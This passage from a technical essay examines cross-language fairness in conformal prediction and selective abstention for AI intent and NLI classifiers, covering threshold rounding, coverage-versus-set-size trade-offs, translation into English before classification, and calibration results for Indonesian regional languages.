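The English lead over the lowest language rose from 30 points to 51. Much of this increase comes from rounding. OpenAI's interface returns probabilities with two decimals, and in one split, 42 of the 51 thresholds admitted every intent with a probability of at least 0.01. A set could then contain a single intent only if all 58 others had rounded to zero. Rounding also explains why Swahili and Javanese overshot the 90% target by 5 or 6 points. With a different nonconformity score, which adds up the probabilities of the options ranked above the correct one, the lead rose only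 from 30 points to 35. The 51-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of the English lead under equal set coverage on an interface that doesn't round.

*On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose Swahili needs a looser threshold than English to reach 90% coverage, and its sets are already larger at any shared threshold. Giving each language its own threshold to reach 90% then makes the Swahili sets larger still and the English sets smaller. One could instead choose thresholds that give both languages the same average set size, somewhere between the two, but then the English sets would contain the correct answer more than 90% of the time and the Swahili sets less than 90%. The choice of threshold therefore determines only whether the languages differ in coverage or in set size.

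The theorem concerns average set size, while the answer rate depends on how many sets contain exactly one option. The two usually move together but don't have to. The effects can also be small. In the paper's test on ten genres of English text, a pooled threshold typically put set coverage 1.5 points off target, and equalising set size shifted coverage by 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues did not test different languages, where the differences are much larger.

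#### Which kind of equality matters

*Beyond Procedure* (2026) points out that set coverage describes an intermediate tool, and that the eventual outcomes for people may differ. An experiment in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) supports this. People used prediction sets to help them make decisions, and equalising set coverage between groups made the outcomes less fair. The paper recommends equalising set size or the share of one-option sets instead. Under the one-option rule, equalising that share would mean equal answer rates.

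That recommendation is hard to apply to a system that acts by itself. In the experiments, a person made every decision and could overrule a misleading set. When the system acts alone, equal answer rates can lead to many more wrong answers in the weaker language. If gpt-6-luna answered exactly half of the XNLI pairs in each language, its selective error would be 8% in English and 29% in Urdu. It seems better to keep selective error equal and accept unequal answer rates, provided that a person who reads Urdu is available to handle the inputs the system doesn't answer.

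The harm from a low answer rate depends on whether that person exists and how long users wait for them. The audit measured neither. A ten-minute delay for a routine request is a minor unfairness, but if nobody who reads Khmer ever checks the queue, users who write in Khmer are effectively denied service. An operator could estimate the harm from its records of waiting times and unresolved requests in each language.

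Thresholds can also leave error rates unequal. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets on which models rely on misleading shortcuts, such as treating a negation word as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five, but it helped the group with the lowest accuracy least. On a set of English sentence pairs, when the model answered half of the pairs instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the lowest group and from 77% to 95% in the next lowest. On photographs of faces, the lowest group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more, because the model was most confident on its mistakes.

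A single threshold seems to narrow the error gap between languages on some tasks and not on others. On XNLI, gpt-6-luna's error rate was 18 points higher in Urdu than in English before any abstention, and it was still 18 points higher among the answers released at a threshold of 0.9. On MASSIVE, the same threshold reduced the gap in error between Javanese and English from 14 points to 3, but Javanese speakers got less than half as many answers.

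Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group once training had made the model about equally accurate on all of them. Customers of a commercial interface can't retrain the model this way, but they can change the text they send it.

### Translating the request into English first

Yao and colleagues translated all 50,000 non-English MASSIVE requests into English with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, and sent the translations to the three interfaces.

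| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| English lead at 0.9 on requests correct in both languages, original | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| The same, translated | 0.8 points | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
| English lead in answer rate at 5% error, original | 17.3 points | 18.0 points | 18.9 points |
| The same, translated | 13.7 points | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |
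| Swahili answer rate at 0.9, original | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| The same, translated | 58% | 72% | 76% |

Translation almost removed the gap at 0.9. The requests were originally in English, and in 18% of cases the translator recovered the original sentence, apart from punctuation and capitals. But the result was nearly the same on the half of the translations least like the originals, where the remaining lead was 0.9 to 2.7 points.

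InjongoIntent provides a stronger check because its African-language requests were not translated from English. The researchers used the same model to translate 640 requests in each of five languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. On Microsoft's interface, translation raised accuracy from 70% to 92% and the answer rate from 43% to 81%. On the other two interfaces, accuracy rose by 5 to 10 percentage points and the answer rate by 18 to 19.

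At a common 5% error target, the benefit of translation on MASSIVE was much smaller, and on gpt-6-luna the gain in the other languages' answer rate was too small to distinguish from chance. Translation apparently raised confidence more than accuracy, probably because the model receives only the English text. If the translator mistakes one Swahili word for another, it may produce a clear English request for the wrong thing, which the model will classify confidently. At the 0.9 threshold, selective error in Swahili rose from 5.8% to 7.1% on gpt-6-luna and from 4.0% to 6.1% on Perplexity's model, though it fell slightly on Microsoft's.

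A threshold certified on native English requests gives no guarantee for requests translated into English. For Swahili, the deployer has to run labelled requests through the same translator the system uses and set the threshold on the results. Translation doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, but it can make the certified system answer more often. The calibration also has to be repeated whenever the translator or the model changes, and such changes can be hard to notice. OpenAI's interface gave no version number for gpt-6-luna, and when the researchers sent the same requests on another day, the decision to answer or abstain changed for about 6% of them.

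#### Regional languages of Indonesia

Translating the input with a small model can hurt accuracy more often than it helps. *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on the sentiment and emotion of sentences in Indonesian regional languages, with preregistered hypotheses. Native speakers had translated the sentences from Indonesian, so the researchers could also give Jev the originals. Using the originals never lowered accuracy, and in Buginese it raised accuracy by 37 points. Machine translation into Indonesian with a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 lowered accuracy in 6 of 13 cases and clearly helped only in Buginese, where Jev was weakest, with a gain of 12 points.

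The two studies used different translators and target languages, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest testing a translator on a few hundred labelled requests in each language before relying on it, particularly if the model already understands the language fairly well.

Jev's ECE was lower in the regional languages than in Indonesian on two of the three datasets, by 3.6 and 2.0 points, and not clearly different on the third, although Fadli and colleagues had expected Jev to be worse calibrated in the regional languages. But the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average selective error over all possible answer rates, was higher in the regional languages on all three datasets, by 0.04 to 0.09.

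The researchers conclude that Jev ranks its own errors less well in these languages. They may be right, but the area under the risk-coverage curve also rises when a model makes more errors. Even with a perfect ranking, the area is about 0.02 for a model that is wrong 20% of the time and 0.05 for one that is wrong 30%. AUROC would separate the two explanations better. In either case, a threshold set on Indonesian would probably let more errors through in Buginese or Madurese, and checking ECE alone would not reveal this.

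They also tried passing Jev's least confident decisions to a second model instead of a person. For emotions, they sent 30% of the decisions to IndoBERT, a small Indonesian model fine-tuned on each regional language. The combination scored 0.676 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each emotion equal weight, compared with 0.629 for Jev alone and 0.647 for IndoBERT alone. This could leave fewer decisions for people to review, but IndoBERT was trained on 3,000 labelled sentences in each language, several times as many as are needed to certify a threshold.
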